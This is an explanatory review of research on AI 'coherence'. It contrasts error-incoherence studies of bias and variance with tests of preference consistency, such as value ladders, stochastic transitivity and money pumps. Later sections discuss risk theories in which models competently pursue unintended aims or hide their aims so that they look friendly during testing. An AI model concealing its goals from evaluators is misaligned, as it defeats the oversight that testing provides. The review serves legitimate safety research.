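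The researchers repeated the analysis with two other open model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. These are not reasoning models, so the researchers had to prompt them to show their working. When a model gave no readable answer, they assigned every option equal probability. This fallback affects log loss and squared error differently, which makes the exact slopes for these two families less trustworthy than those for Qwen3.

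Greater accuracy alone could explain the rise on the hardest questions. Under the two-option formula, a small model that misses a hard question nine times out of ten has a variance share of 10%, while a larger model that misses it half the time has a share of 50%. Graham and colleagues make this argument for log loss and conclude that growing accuracy alone can produce the study's main trend.

But accuracy also improved on the easy questions, where the share fell. The most likely reason is that larger models stopped making occasional slips, so their remaining errors were mostly on questions they always missed. These would include questions with a wrong answer key.

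The two trends may be stages of the same process. As models improve, they go from always missing a question, to sometimes solving it, to always solving it, and variance comes from the middle stage. Larger models are moving hard questions into that stage and easy questions out of it. If this explanation is right, error incoherence on today's hardest exam questions should eventually fall, once models find those questions easy.

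### The dispute over size

A critic on LessWrong accuses the paper of selective emphasis. The paper's abstract highlights "several settings" in which larger models were more incoherent, but by the critic's count, most experiments showed either no change or greater coherence with size. In Gemma 3, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. The critic attributes the increases in Qwen3 to noise.

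The critic also had to correct the post, which originally said that coherence increased with size in "almost every experiment". A commenter objected that the results were more mixed and that Claude Opus 4 was less coherent than the smaller Sonnet 4 on one task. The post now says that coherence was unchanged or increased in most experiments, which is a fair description of the results for ordinary language models. Coherence rose more clearly with size in small models trained to imitate a mathematical procedure.

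One of the study's authors replied that size does not consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed set of tasks, whereas the link between task length and error incoherence is extremely robust, and based the conclusion on both findings. Hägele and colleagues expect people to give more powerful models longer and more complex tasks. Since error incoherence rises with task length, the errors people encounter would then become less coherent even if size itself had no effect.

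This is a better argument than the claim that size itself makes errors less coherent, and the Qwen3 results support it, because length predicted error incoherence almost regardless of model size. But it assumes that the pattern continues for tasks much longer than those in the study, and that better models will need as many steps as their predecessors. A repair that took a 2025 model 200 actions, many of them to undo its own mistakes, might take a stronger model 40. Whether failures become less coherent therefore depends on whether people assign longer tasks faster than models reduce the number of steps they need.

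The reanalysis by Graham and colleagues, in which the largest models came out more consistent than the smallest, used four other measures:

- **Answer entropy** measures how widely the attempts are spread over the options.
- **Self-disagreement** is how often two attempts at the same question give different answers.
- **Flip rate** is how often an attempt departs from the model's most common answer.
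- **Lapse rate** is how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right.

The result held even on the hardest fifth of MMLU, and on both the full GPQA exam and its hardest fifth.

On the original measure, the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models still scored higher than the smallest on the hardest fifth of MMLU. The two analyses differ because the original measure divides by total error, which shrinks as models improve. The alternative measures (entropy, self-disagreement and flip rate) also depend on accuracy. They don't use the answer key, so a model can improve on all three just by giving the right answer more reliably.

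The alternative measures are more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with hard exam questions, and they show that larger models are steadier. The original measure is useful for deciding what to do after a failure, because it indicates whether another attempt is likely to help. By that measure, there is only weak evidence that larger models' errors are more scattered on hard questions, and growing accuracy may explain much of the apparent increase. There is better evidence that size does not reliably make those errors more uniform.

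Hägele and colleagues have revised their wording in response to criticism. *From drift to hot mess failures* recounts that one of them proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. In the conference abstract, they wrote that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. In the current version, they write that the models' failures become more incoherent. They also changed the heading "Variance dominates on complex tasks" in the accompanying blog post, limiting the claim to errors on long tasks. The paper is still slightly inconsistent about size. Larger systems are "sometimes" more incoherent in one heading and "often" more incoherent in the title of a figure, and "sometimes" fits the results better.

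### Averaging several attempts

Averaging attempts should reduce errors that differ between them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, averaged the stated probabilities in batches of up to 32, and compared ten non-overlapping batches of the same size. Averaging E answers reduced variance to about 1/E of its original value and did not change bias.

Theory predicts exactly this for independent attempts. If B² is the squared bias and V is the variance of a single attempt, then

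Error incoherence after averaging = V / (V + E × B²)

Suppose bias and variance each make up half of the error in a single attempt. Averaging four attempts reduces variance to 20% of the remaining error, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 3%. With 32 attempts, the total error falls by a little under half, and further averaging cannot reduce it below the bias. The remaining errors are also more uniform, because they are mostly the ones the model makes every time.

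Averaging is of little use once an agent has deleted a file or sent an email.

Combining different models does not reliably remove the bias either, because models tend to share their mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59. With a correlation of ρ, N answers are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 answers were equivalent to only about 1.65. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than between them, so choosing models from more developers would not have helped much.

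### Newer models

The reanalysis of the exam data used the same 2025 answers, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of that year. Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions that had a clear-cut answer or involved high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the replies into incompatible positions.

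The models rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, they took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of questions. On average, their replies were as varied as if they had held 1.06 equally common positions per question.

Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they don't treat a good score as proof of coherence. The result fits the earlier finding that larger models become more consistent on easy questions. It has no bearing on the finding about length, because the models answered without tools and, in most cases, with reasoning turned off or set low.

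## The view that preference tests overstate consistency

The conflict between the two findings would largely disappear if preference tests made models look more consistent than they are. Models would then be inconsistent in both their choices and their failures, and the rise in preference coherence would come partly from an easy test.

Recent models do well on the standard test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utility scores predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models. Even Qwen3.5-9B, with only 9 billion parameters, reached 93.6%. But utility scores can fit a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes without showing how the model would choose if one of those outcomes changed. Several research groups have therefore looked for contradictions that the standard test does not detect.

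### Value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took outcomes from the preference study and made each one better or worse in steps. In one original outcome, a human is happy for ten minutes. The three steps above it are notably strong happiness, happiness that matches the best moment of the person's life, and happiness beyond anything they have felt. The three steps below it go down to a faint flicker of contentment.

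Suppose a model would rather make a human happy for ten minutes than save an alligator from death, and would rather make the human very happy than just happy. It should then also choose making the human very happy over saving the alligator. If it chooses to save the alligator instead, its preferences form a cycle.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 146 of these seven-step ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a clear order. The researchers kept 100 and had each model choose between every step and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, with each option listed first half the time. Each ladder and alternative give a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next one up, a condition the researchers call strict monotonicity.

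The table shows the share of curves that passed for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

An average of 59.5% of curves passed across the study's 16 configurations. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, but more than half of its curves still had a reversal. On the standard test, GPT-5.4 Mini's choices fit a utility function with 94.3% accuracy in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, but barely half of its ladder curves passed when it ran without reasoning.

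Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, and the smallest one with reasoning beat the largest one without it. The researchers conclude that reasoning matters more than size. However, GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning on.

### How serious a reversal is

The strict score counts a reversal as a failure whether or not it implies a cycle. If happiness beats the alligator 60% of the time and stronger happiness beats it only 40% of the time, the model's majority choices form a cycle. If the win rate instead falls from 90% to 80%, there is no cycle, because the model still prefers both kinds of happiness to the alligator.

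The score is also demanding because a curve fails if any of its six steps goes the wrong way. If reversals were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about one step in twelve was a reversal. The researchers anticipated this objection and measured how closely each curve matched the nearest curve without reversals. The average fit (R²) was 0.932, where 1 is perfect. The two measures can differ widely. Only 10.1% of the curves from GLM-4.5 Base, a model without assistant training, passed, but its fit was 0.964, among the best in the study.

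The score can also overstate consistency. A model that chose the alligator at every step would produce a flat curve and pass, and Claude Opus 4.6's average curve is notably flat. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Flat curves can be reasonable when the alternative is much better or much worse than every step, but they provide little evidence of whether a model responds coherently to improvements.

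Another objection is that language models both wrote the ladders and judged them. The researchers acknowledge that steps that look distinct to GPT-5.5 might be almost equivalent to other models. The 97.3% accuracy in direct comparisons answers much of this objection, because it shows that the tested models agree with the order of the steps. But it is easier to tell which of two descriptions is better when they are side by side and differ in only one respect. The same difference may have little effect when the model compares unlike things, such as happiness and an alligator.

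The researchers argue that generic noise cannot explain the reversals because the reversals cluster in contested subjects. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom. However, life and species has four ladders, personal freedom has three, and religion, another weak category, has one. That is too few to tell whether the subject or the wording of particular ladders explains the differences.

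### Strong stochastic transitivity

Choice theorists have consistency conditions for preferences that vary from one reply to the next. One of these, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that majority choices contain no cycle. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies this condition to AI models.

Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the percentages. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, then

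P(A over C) ≥ max( P(A over B), P(B over C) )

For example, a model that chooses coffee over tea 70% of the time and tea over juice 80% of the time must choose coffee over juice at least 80% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that if choices depend only on where the options lie along a single scale, coffee is at least as far from juice as tea is, so the choice between coffee and juice should be at least as clear as the choice between tea and juice.

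Every real dip in a ladder curve breaks this stronger rule if the model prefers the higher step in a direct comparison. A model can therefore have very few cycles and still fail many ladders.

Chawla and colleagues used the strong condition to test whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices of seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of the condition and simulated how large a shortfall noise alone would produce. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case, even when they analyzed each prompt wording and option order separately.

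In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. Consistent rankings can still produce a cycle when combined, as Condorcet showed for voting in the 18th century. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

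- coffee, tea, juice
- tea, juice, coffee
- juice, coffee, tea

It will choose coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each two thirds of the time.

To test this explanation, the researchers fitted up to five rankings to each model's choices and used them to predict its choices on held-out pairs. In most cases, several rankings predicted the choices at least as well as one, and the gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on moral dilemmas behaved like a mixture of about 4.9 equally common rankings.

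These rankings are not necessarily competing sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked US cities by population, it put Denver, the 19th largest, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. That looks like confusion about a fact, and some inconsistency in moral choices could have a similar cause.

The test also assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then predicts that the AI will choose A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% of the time, and A over C only 74% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though there is a single ranking, because A's utility has a much larger standard deviation than the others.

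Something like this may explain the results for Gemma 4 31B. Its choices violated the strong condition more than the simulated noise did on all four tasks, but a single ranking was enough to describe them on three. The violations are therefore good evidence against a single ranking with equal noise, but weaker evidence against a single ranking of any kind.

The moral-values test by Wasson and colleagues gives less support to the idea of several rankings. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted one ranking by majority, but only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

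A mixture can be harder to fit because it has to match the percentages as well as the majorities. If a model always chooses coffee over tea and tea over juice, every ranking in the mixture must put coffee above juice. Choosing coffee over juice only half the time would rule out a mixture without creating a majority cycle. A smaller departure would also rule one out, such as choosing coffee over tea 99% of the time, tea over juice 99% and coffee over juice 97%.

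Only eight of the 60 sets followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and GPT-5.2 accounted for six of them. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, the reversal moved violations of physical care from worst of the seven to second least bad in Grok's ranking.

Still, 36 sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. If a model chose at random in each of a set's 21 pairs, only about one set in 416 would fit a ranking, so the models' moral choices do have a real structure, though a fragile one. All five models had reasoning turned off, so the test does not show whether reasoning would make the structure less fragile.

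### Position effects and irrelevant alternatives

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that highly transitive choices can still depend on irrelevant details. Twelve models, all without reasoning, chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. On a transitivity scale where 1 means no cycles, eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. All twelve also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one worse on both counts.

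The researchers corrected for position effects before calculating these scores. To measure those effects, they offered models pairs of identical portfolios. An unbiased model would choose each position equally often. Their index is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always picks the same position. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which corresponds to choosing one position more than 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, with 0.836.

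The researchers consider this harmless, because an investor gets the same portfolio either way. That is true only of identical options.

They also tested whether choices were independent of irrelevant alternatives. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the original two, which should not have changed the odds between those two. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same. It ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to about a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn even odds into 15 to 1.

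According to the researchers, the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. If an irrelevant option can change how often a model chooses one outcome over another, the distances between the preference study's utility scores partly reflect how the question was asked.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested distances more directly by having models estimate what a person would pay for different items. If a model estimates $5 for one item and $3 for another, it should also estimate that the person would need $2 to be indifferent to swapping the first for the second. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. Because the models were judging another person's preferences, the contradictions may reflect poor estimates rather than incoherence in the models'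 own values.

### Next-word prediction and cycles

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are bound to have intransitive preferences, however large they become. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its training rewards it for spreading probability over all the plausible ones. Goldstein assumes that its answers to related questions reflect the same underlying uncertainty. For preferences, that means uncertainty over complete rankings, as in this example:

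| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

Rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60%, as do rankings that put B above C and rankings that put C above A. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Somebody could exploit these choices with a money pump. Goldstein thinks this might even help people control a dangerous AI, by using such trades to drain its resources.

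The argument applies when a model answers each question in a separate conversation. Within one conversation, a model can use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

Goldstein's claim that a cycle is guaranteed once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings is too strong for a model that gives its most probable answer. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to choosing coffee over tea, 60% to tea over juice, and 69% to coffee over juice. It is uncertain about every choice, but its most probable answers do not form a cycle. These percentages can come from a mixture in which no ranking has more than a 29% probability, so they are compatible with Goldstein's assumptions.

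A next-word predictor can also, in principle, use utilities. A language model gives every possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that, within a single question, this is equivalent to adding random noise to each option's utility and choosing the option with the highest total. If the scores reflect the same utilities across questions, the model's most probable answers will be transitive.

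Goldstein's argument is stronger when a model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. The model in the drinks example would then produce a cycle in about 22% of sets of three single replies. But measured rates are much lower. Mazeika and colleagues found cycle rates below 1% in the largest models, and four of the twelve models in the portfolio study, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, had no cycles after the correction for position.

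A model with a low rate of preference cycles can still be exploited, because a money pump requires only one cycle. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so a cycle rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cycles. But Goldstein's larger doubt is whether language models can have beliefs and desires. Goldstein accepts that a model with beliefs and desires could have occasional cycles, and leaves open how common cycles are. They appear to be rare in choices between pairs of outcomes.

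### Whether the trend with size survives

A test can exaggerate how consistent models are and still correctly show that larger models are more consistent. To show that the trend itself is an artifact, researchers would have to find that consistency does not improve with size on stricter tests, and so far they have run those tests on few model sizes.

The ladder study's main evidence comes from the three GPT-5.4 models. Mini beat the standard model, but the standard model beat Nano without reasoning and roughly tied with it when both used reasoning. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and the researchers suggest that this process, called distillation, may make the smaller models more coherent. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. Outside that family, Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with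 reasoning. This suggests that size is not the main influence on ladder scores, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

The portfolio study includes three pairs of models from the same family and generation. Transitivity was the same or higher in the larger model each time, while independence from irrelevant alternatives was lower:

| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Independence from irrelevant alternatives |
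|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 |

Part of the decline may come from larger models having stronger preferences. If a model's choices depend heavily on value, the same small shift in how it values a portfolio changes the odds more. The larger Llama model responded to differences in value about four times as strongly as the smaller one, and the larger Qwen model about twice as strongly. Stronger preferences do not explain the result for GPT-4o, which responded no more strongly than GPT-4o mini.

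Chawla and colleagues found mixed results. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity beyond what noise would produce were smaller in Gemma 4 31B than in the older Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. They were also smaller in Qwen 3.6 35B than in the older Qwen 2.5 14B for jokes and city populations, but more than twice as large for moral dilemmas.

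## The view that the two measures describe different things

On this view, the two studies use the word "coherence" for largely different properties. Even if models' preferences are as consistent as the standard test suggests, that wouldn't contradict the error study, because larger models can have both more coherent preferences and less coherent failures.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a commenter recalled a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". The essay criticizes researchers who name software or mathematics after a human trait, experiment on it, and announce discoveries about the trait. The commenter was objecting to the error study's use of "incoherence", but the same criticism applies equally to the preference study's use of "values".

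### The measures side by side

| | Preference study | Error study |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers repeat | A choice between two outcomes, 20 times | An exam question or coding task, about 30 times |
| Right answer | None | Necessary, because bias is the distance from it |
| Irrelevant changes to the prompt | Researchers average them out (option order) | They count as variance (example questions) |
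| Split answers | Utility fit ignores them | They are the variance |
| Result | A level: how many held-out choices the scores predict | A share: how much of the error is variance |
| A model that answers at random | About 50%, in effect the bottom of the scale | 50%, the middle of the scale |
| A model that always answers "A" | No ranking at all | 0, perfectly consistent errors |

Random answers produce about the worst possible utility fit. On an exam scored by squared error, they produce an error incoherence of 50%, regardless of how many options each question has. A model that answers two-option questions correctly 95% of the time has an error incoherence of 95%, so by this measure its errors are less coherent than those of random guessing.

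The two measures would give opposite results for a model that always answers "A". Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders, so the model would seem indifferent between all 500 outcomes. In the error study, its mistakes would never vary, so its error incoherence would be 0. RobertM, who wrote the LessWrong critique, uses this example to object to the error measure, and Sohl-Dickstein agrees that the model would score as perfectly coherent.

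Even within the error study, "variance" has more than one meaning. On the exams, it comes from differences between attempts at the same question. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They ran each model from 4,096 starting points and always took its most probable output, so the same start led to the same path every time. The variance in this experiment therefore comes from differences between starting points.

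### What a majority label hides

The utility fit uses only which outcome won the majority of a model's replies. In the earlier example, a model chooses a kayak over a coffee mug 84% of the time. About one reply in six goes to the mug, but the kayak wins a majority of 20 replies more than 99.9% of the time. If the model treats every pair this way and its favorites form no cycles, its utility fit can be 100%.

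The same replies could also be answers to an exam question with two options. If the kayak is the right answer, the model is wrong on 16% of attempts, and variance makes up 84% of its squared error. If the mug is the right answer, the model is wrong on 84% of attempts, and variance makes up only 16% of its squared error. The utility fit is the same in both cases because it doesn't use an answer key.

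| Replies that go to the favorite | Chance that it wins a majority of 20 | Variance share if the favorite is right | Variance share if the favorite is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 55% | 45% |
| 70% | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| 84% | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

The model's replies get less noisy from the top row to the bottom. Its recorded preferences become more consistent, while on questions where its most likely answer is right, its error shrinks but a larger share of it comes from variance. Reducing noise can therefore make a model look more coherent in one study and less coherent in the other, so the two findings about size are compatible. This does not explain the finding about length, because the model replies with a single letter in the preference study, which has nothing comparable to a long run.

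Taking the majority answer changes the measured error more than averaging answers, which Hägele and colleagues tried on GPQA. If the kayak is the right answer, averaging 20 of the model's replies leaves the squared bias at 0.026 (0.16²) but reduces the variance from 0.134 to 0.007, so variance falls from 84% of the error to about 21%. A majority vote over the same 20 replies would almost always give the right answer, removing nearly all the error. If the error study had kept only the most common answer from its 30 attempts at each question, it would have had no variance to report.

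An appendix to the error study defines a third version of variance as the chance that an attempt differs from the model's most common answer. The majority label discards exactly this variation. Bias in this version is 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. In the kayak example, the variance is 16% whichever option is right. Hägele and colleagues did not calculate a variance share from this version because bias and variance do not simply add up across questions, since departing from the most common answer adds error when that answer is right but can remove error when it is wrong.

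This version of variance allows a direct comparison of the two lines of research. It equals the flip rate in the reanalysis by Graham and colleagues, and also 100% minus the preference study's decisiveness score. GPT-4o's decisiveness of 90.3% means about one reply in ten went to the less popular outcome. Decisiveness rose with capability in the preference study, and the flip rate on exams was lower in the largest models than in the smallest. The findings about size agree when researchers measure the same thing on both kinds of task, which is the best evidence that the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure.

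### Competing senses of "coherence"

Ethan Perez, one of the error study's authors, conceded in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. He proposed the name "cross-sample error-consistency". He also mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the study had not examined: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run agree with one another.

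The study measured how much errors vary between runs, which is easy to confuse with consistency within a run. Suppose an agent misreads a bug report and spends fifty steps carefully fixing a fault that does not exist. On the next attempt, it misreads the report differently and fixes another nonexistent fault. Each run follows one mistaken idea from beginning to end, but if the two repairs fail different tests, the error incoherence will be high.

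David Johnston, another commenter, doubts that a capable system could keep behaving like this. A model that picked a new aim at random for each run would need to keep that aim throughout the run. If it lost track of what it was doing yesterday, it might pick another aim today and make little progress. This seems plausible for projects that last weeks, but the error study did not test it.

A third commenter suggested names for two more senses of coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together, compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. The commenter judged that Google has less relative coherence now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. Similarly, a student who crams theorems from a textbook can solve more problems but may not see how the new theorems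 relate to the rest of mathematics.

The preference study's search for cycles is a narrow test of relative coherence. Someone with cyclic preferences loses money to a money pump, and could keep that money by changing a single preference. Absolute coherence is closer to being able to finish a long task. A model's failures could be scattered because its parts work badly together or because the task is too big for it, so error incoherence does not match either sense.

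Another commenter thought the distinction didn't matter because AI companies are deliberately building systems that stay coherent over long tasks. That is a good reason to expect more absolute coherence, but relative coherence may not follow, because a large company can finish huge projects even while its departments work against each other.

The opinion survey behind the hot mess theory mixed several senses together. Six people ranked 60 entities by coherence, using a question phrased in three ways:

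- how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior
- how well its behavior fits a consistent set of goals
- how far it avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"

A commenter pointed out that a thermostat ranks above Google under the first two phrasings only because it has one simple goal. The third phrasing concerns whether an entity's parts work against each other, which can happen with simple or complicated goals.

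The first phrasing is close to the preference study's definition of coherence, and here the results do conflict. The respondents ranked smarter entities as less coherent, while Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fits the choices of more capable models better. Six people's impressions are much weaker evidence than thousands of recorded choices per model. However, the respondents judged everything an entity does, while the preference study covers only answers to questions.

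### Whether the makeup of errors matters

The error study's measure does not reflect how much error there is. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so nearly all of its error is variance. If the second number is the squared bias, this is roughly a model that gets a two-option question wrong once in a thousand attempts. RobertM asks why its high error incoherence should reassure anyone that it will not coherently pursue goals that conflict with human interests. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* treats this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether the study's definition captures what people mean by coherence.

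Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better situation. If such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would vary between copies and over time. Sohl-Dickstein makes an exception for models that developers train, by mistake or deliberately, to pursue a harmful goal.

The claim about copies follows from the measure, at least for tasks like those tested, but the claim about time does not. Sohl-Dickstein supports the latter with the finding on task length, but that finding compares separate runs, and Perez acknowledged that the study did not examine consistency within a run. A model that went wrong once in a thousand runs and competently carried out a different harmful plan each time would also have errors that were nearly all variance.

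Sohl-Dickstein's broader defense is that how often models make errors is a separate question from how much of the error is bias and how much is variance. AI companies work hard to make errors rarer but put little effort into whether the remaining errors are bias or variance. Models will get better at what they were trained to do, and the study is about how they will fail when they do fail. This is a good reason to study the makeup of errors, just as an airline needs to know both how often its engines fail and whether the failures come from one faulty part.

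Johnston connects the makeup of errors to a theory of AI risk in which some researchers expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the aims its developers tried to give it. Such a model would tend to fail by competently doing the same wrong thing each time. Johnston's example is a game-playing agent that learned to travel to the right instead of going for a coin. If the errors of very capable models were mostly variance, that would count against the theory, but Johnston thinks the error study provides only extremely weak evidence on this point.

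Bias includes false beliefs as well as wrong aims, which is one reason for caution. RobertM raises a similar objection to the experiment with very small models. Those models' bias came from a lack of ability, so it provides little evidence about models that can do what their developers want but are inclined to do something else.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about models that hide their aims. RobertM thinks the study in effect assumes that no model does this, and told Johnston that such models would look friendly during testing. Sohl-Dickstein counts their failures as bias, because they would consistently produce an outcome their developers did not want. RobertM is right about the tests, since a model that behaves well throughout them adds nothing to the measured bias.

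Sohl-Dickstein also argues that measured trends will predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments will. Trends in a model's total loss, the quantity that training reduces, have often held from toy systems up to large models. But the split between bias and variance is harder to extrapolate than the total error. Suppose squared bias and variance start out equal, and each tenfold increase in model size divides squared bias by 4 and variance by 3. After three such increases, the total error has fallen by 97%, and variance makes up 70% of what remains. If the two rates are swapped, the total error falls by the same amount, but variance makes up 30% of what remains.

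A modest difference between the two rates therefore determines which kind of error dominates, and in the Qwen3 models that difference depended on how hard the questions were.

### Which measure predicts conduct

Both findings can be true if the two measures describe different things, but it is still unclear whether either measure predicts what a model will do. The preference study's scores might predict which outcomes an agent will try to bring about, but the study came closest to testing this with its open questions, which involved only hypothetical choices.

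The error study had models repair software, but it scored only which unit tests passed. Repairs that use different methods therefore count as identical if they fail the same tests, while nearly identical repairs count as different if a typo makes one fail a test that the other passes.

Error incoherence also does not seem to be a stable trait of a model. Johnston pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4's errors were more coherent than those of o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less coherent on others. A model's score on one task may therefore be of little use in predicting how it will fail on another.

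The published results also do not show whether models with more consistent preferences fail more consistently. None of the reasoning models in the error study's main results is among the 33 models listed in the preference study. These methods could measure a model's stated preferences among outcomes and how much its failures vary on exams and software repairs, but neither study tested whether those scores predict how the model would behave in a job such as running a warehouse for a month.

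## The view that single choices are consistent and long runs are not

A model answers a preference test question with one letter, but it may take 200 actions to repair software, many of which depend on earlier ones. Small deviations build up, so a model could make each choice quite consistently and still reach a different result on every run. On this view, both studies can be right because the preference study measures single choices and the error study measures long chains of them.

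In the preference study, GPT-4o chose the outcome it favored in each pair 90.3% of the time on average. If a task required 20 choices in a row, and GPT-4o had that same chance of making its usual choice at each step, it would make its usual choice all 20 times in only 13% of runs. The other runs would each include at least one different choice, often at different points.

### How small errors compound

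Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. Its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is then pᵗ. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A model that makes a tenth as many errors has about the same chance of completing a task ten times as long, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is also about 0.37.

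*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the same assumptions to calculate a model's horizon, the number of steps H at which its success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 99% | about 69 steps | 37% | under 0.01% |
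| 99.9% | about 690 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 steps | 99% | 90% |

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide where he called models of this kind "doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* draws a more hopeful conclusion. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a short test.

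Compounding explains why long runs fail more often, but not why their failures vary. On a pass-or-fail task, the share of the squared error due to variance equals the success rate. For a model that is right 99% of the time per step, that share would be 90% on a 10-step task, 37% on a 100-step task and 5% on a 300-step task. Under simple compounding, bias should therefore account for more of the error on longer tasks, the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues found. Runs that go wrong in different ways add to the variance only if the scoring distinguishes those failures, as the unit tests in SWE-bench partly do.

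### Why noise accumulates

A blindfolded person trying to walk along a straight line might stray left or right at random, typically by 1 cm per step. Some of these errors would cancel, but their variances add. After 100 steps the variance would be 100 cm², so the walker would typically be 10 cm off the line. Nothing pulls the walker back to the line, so the spread would keep growing.

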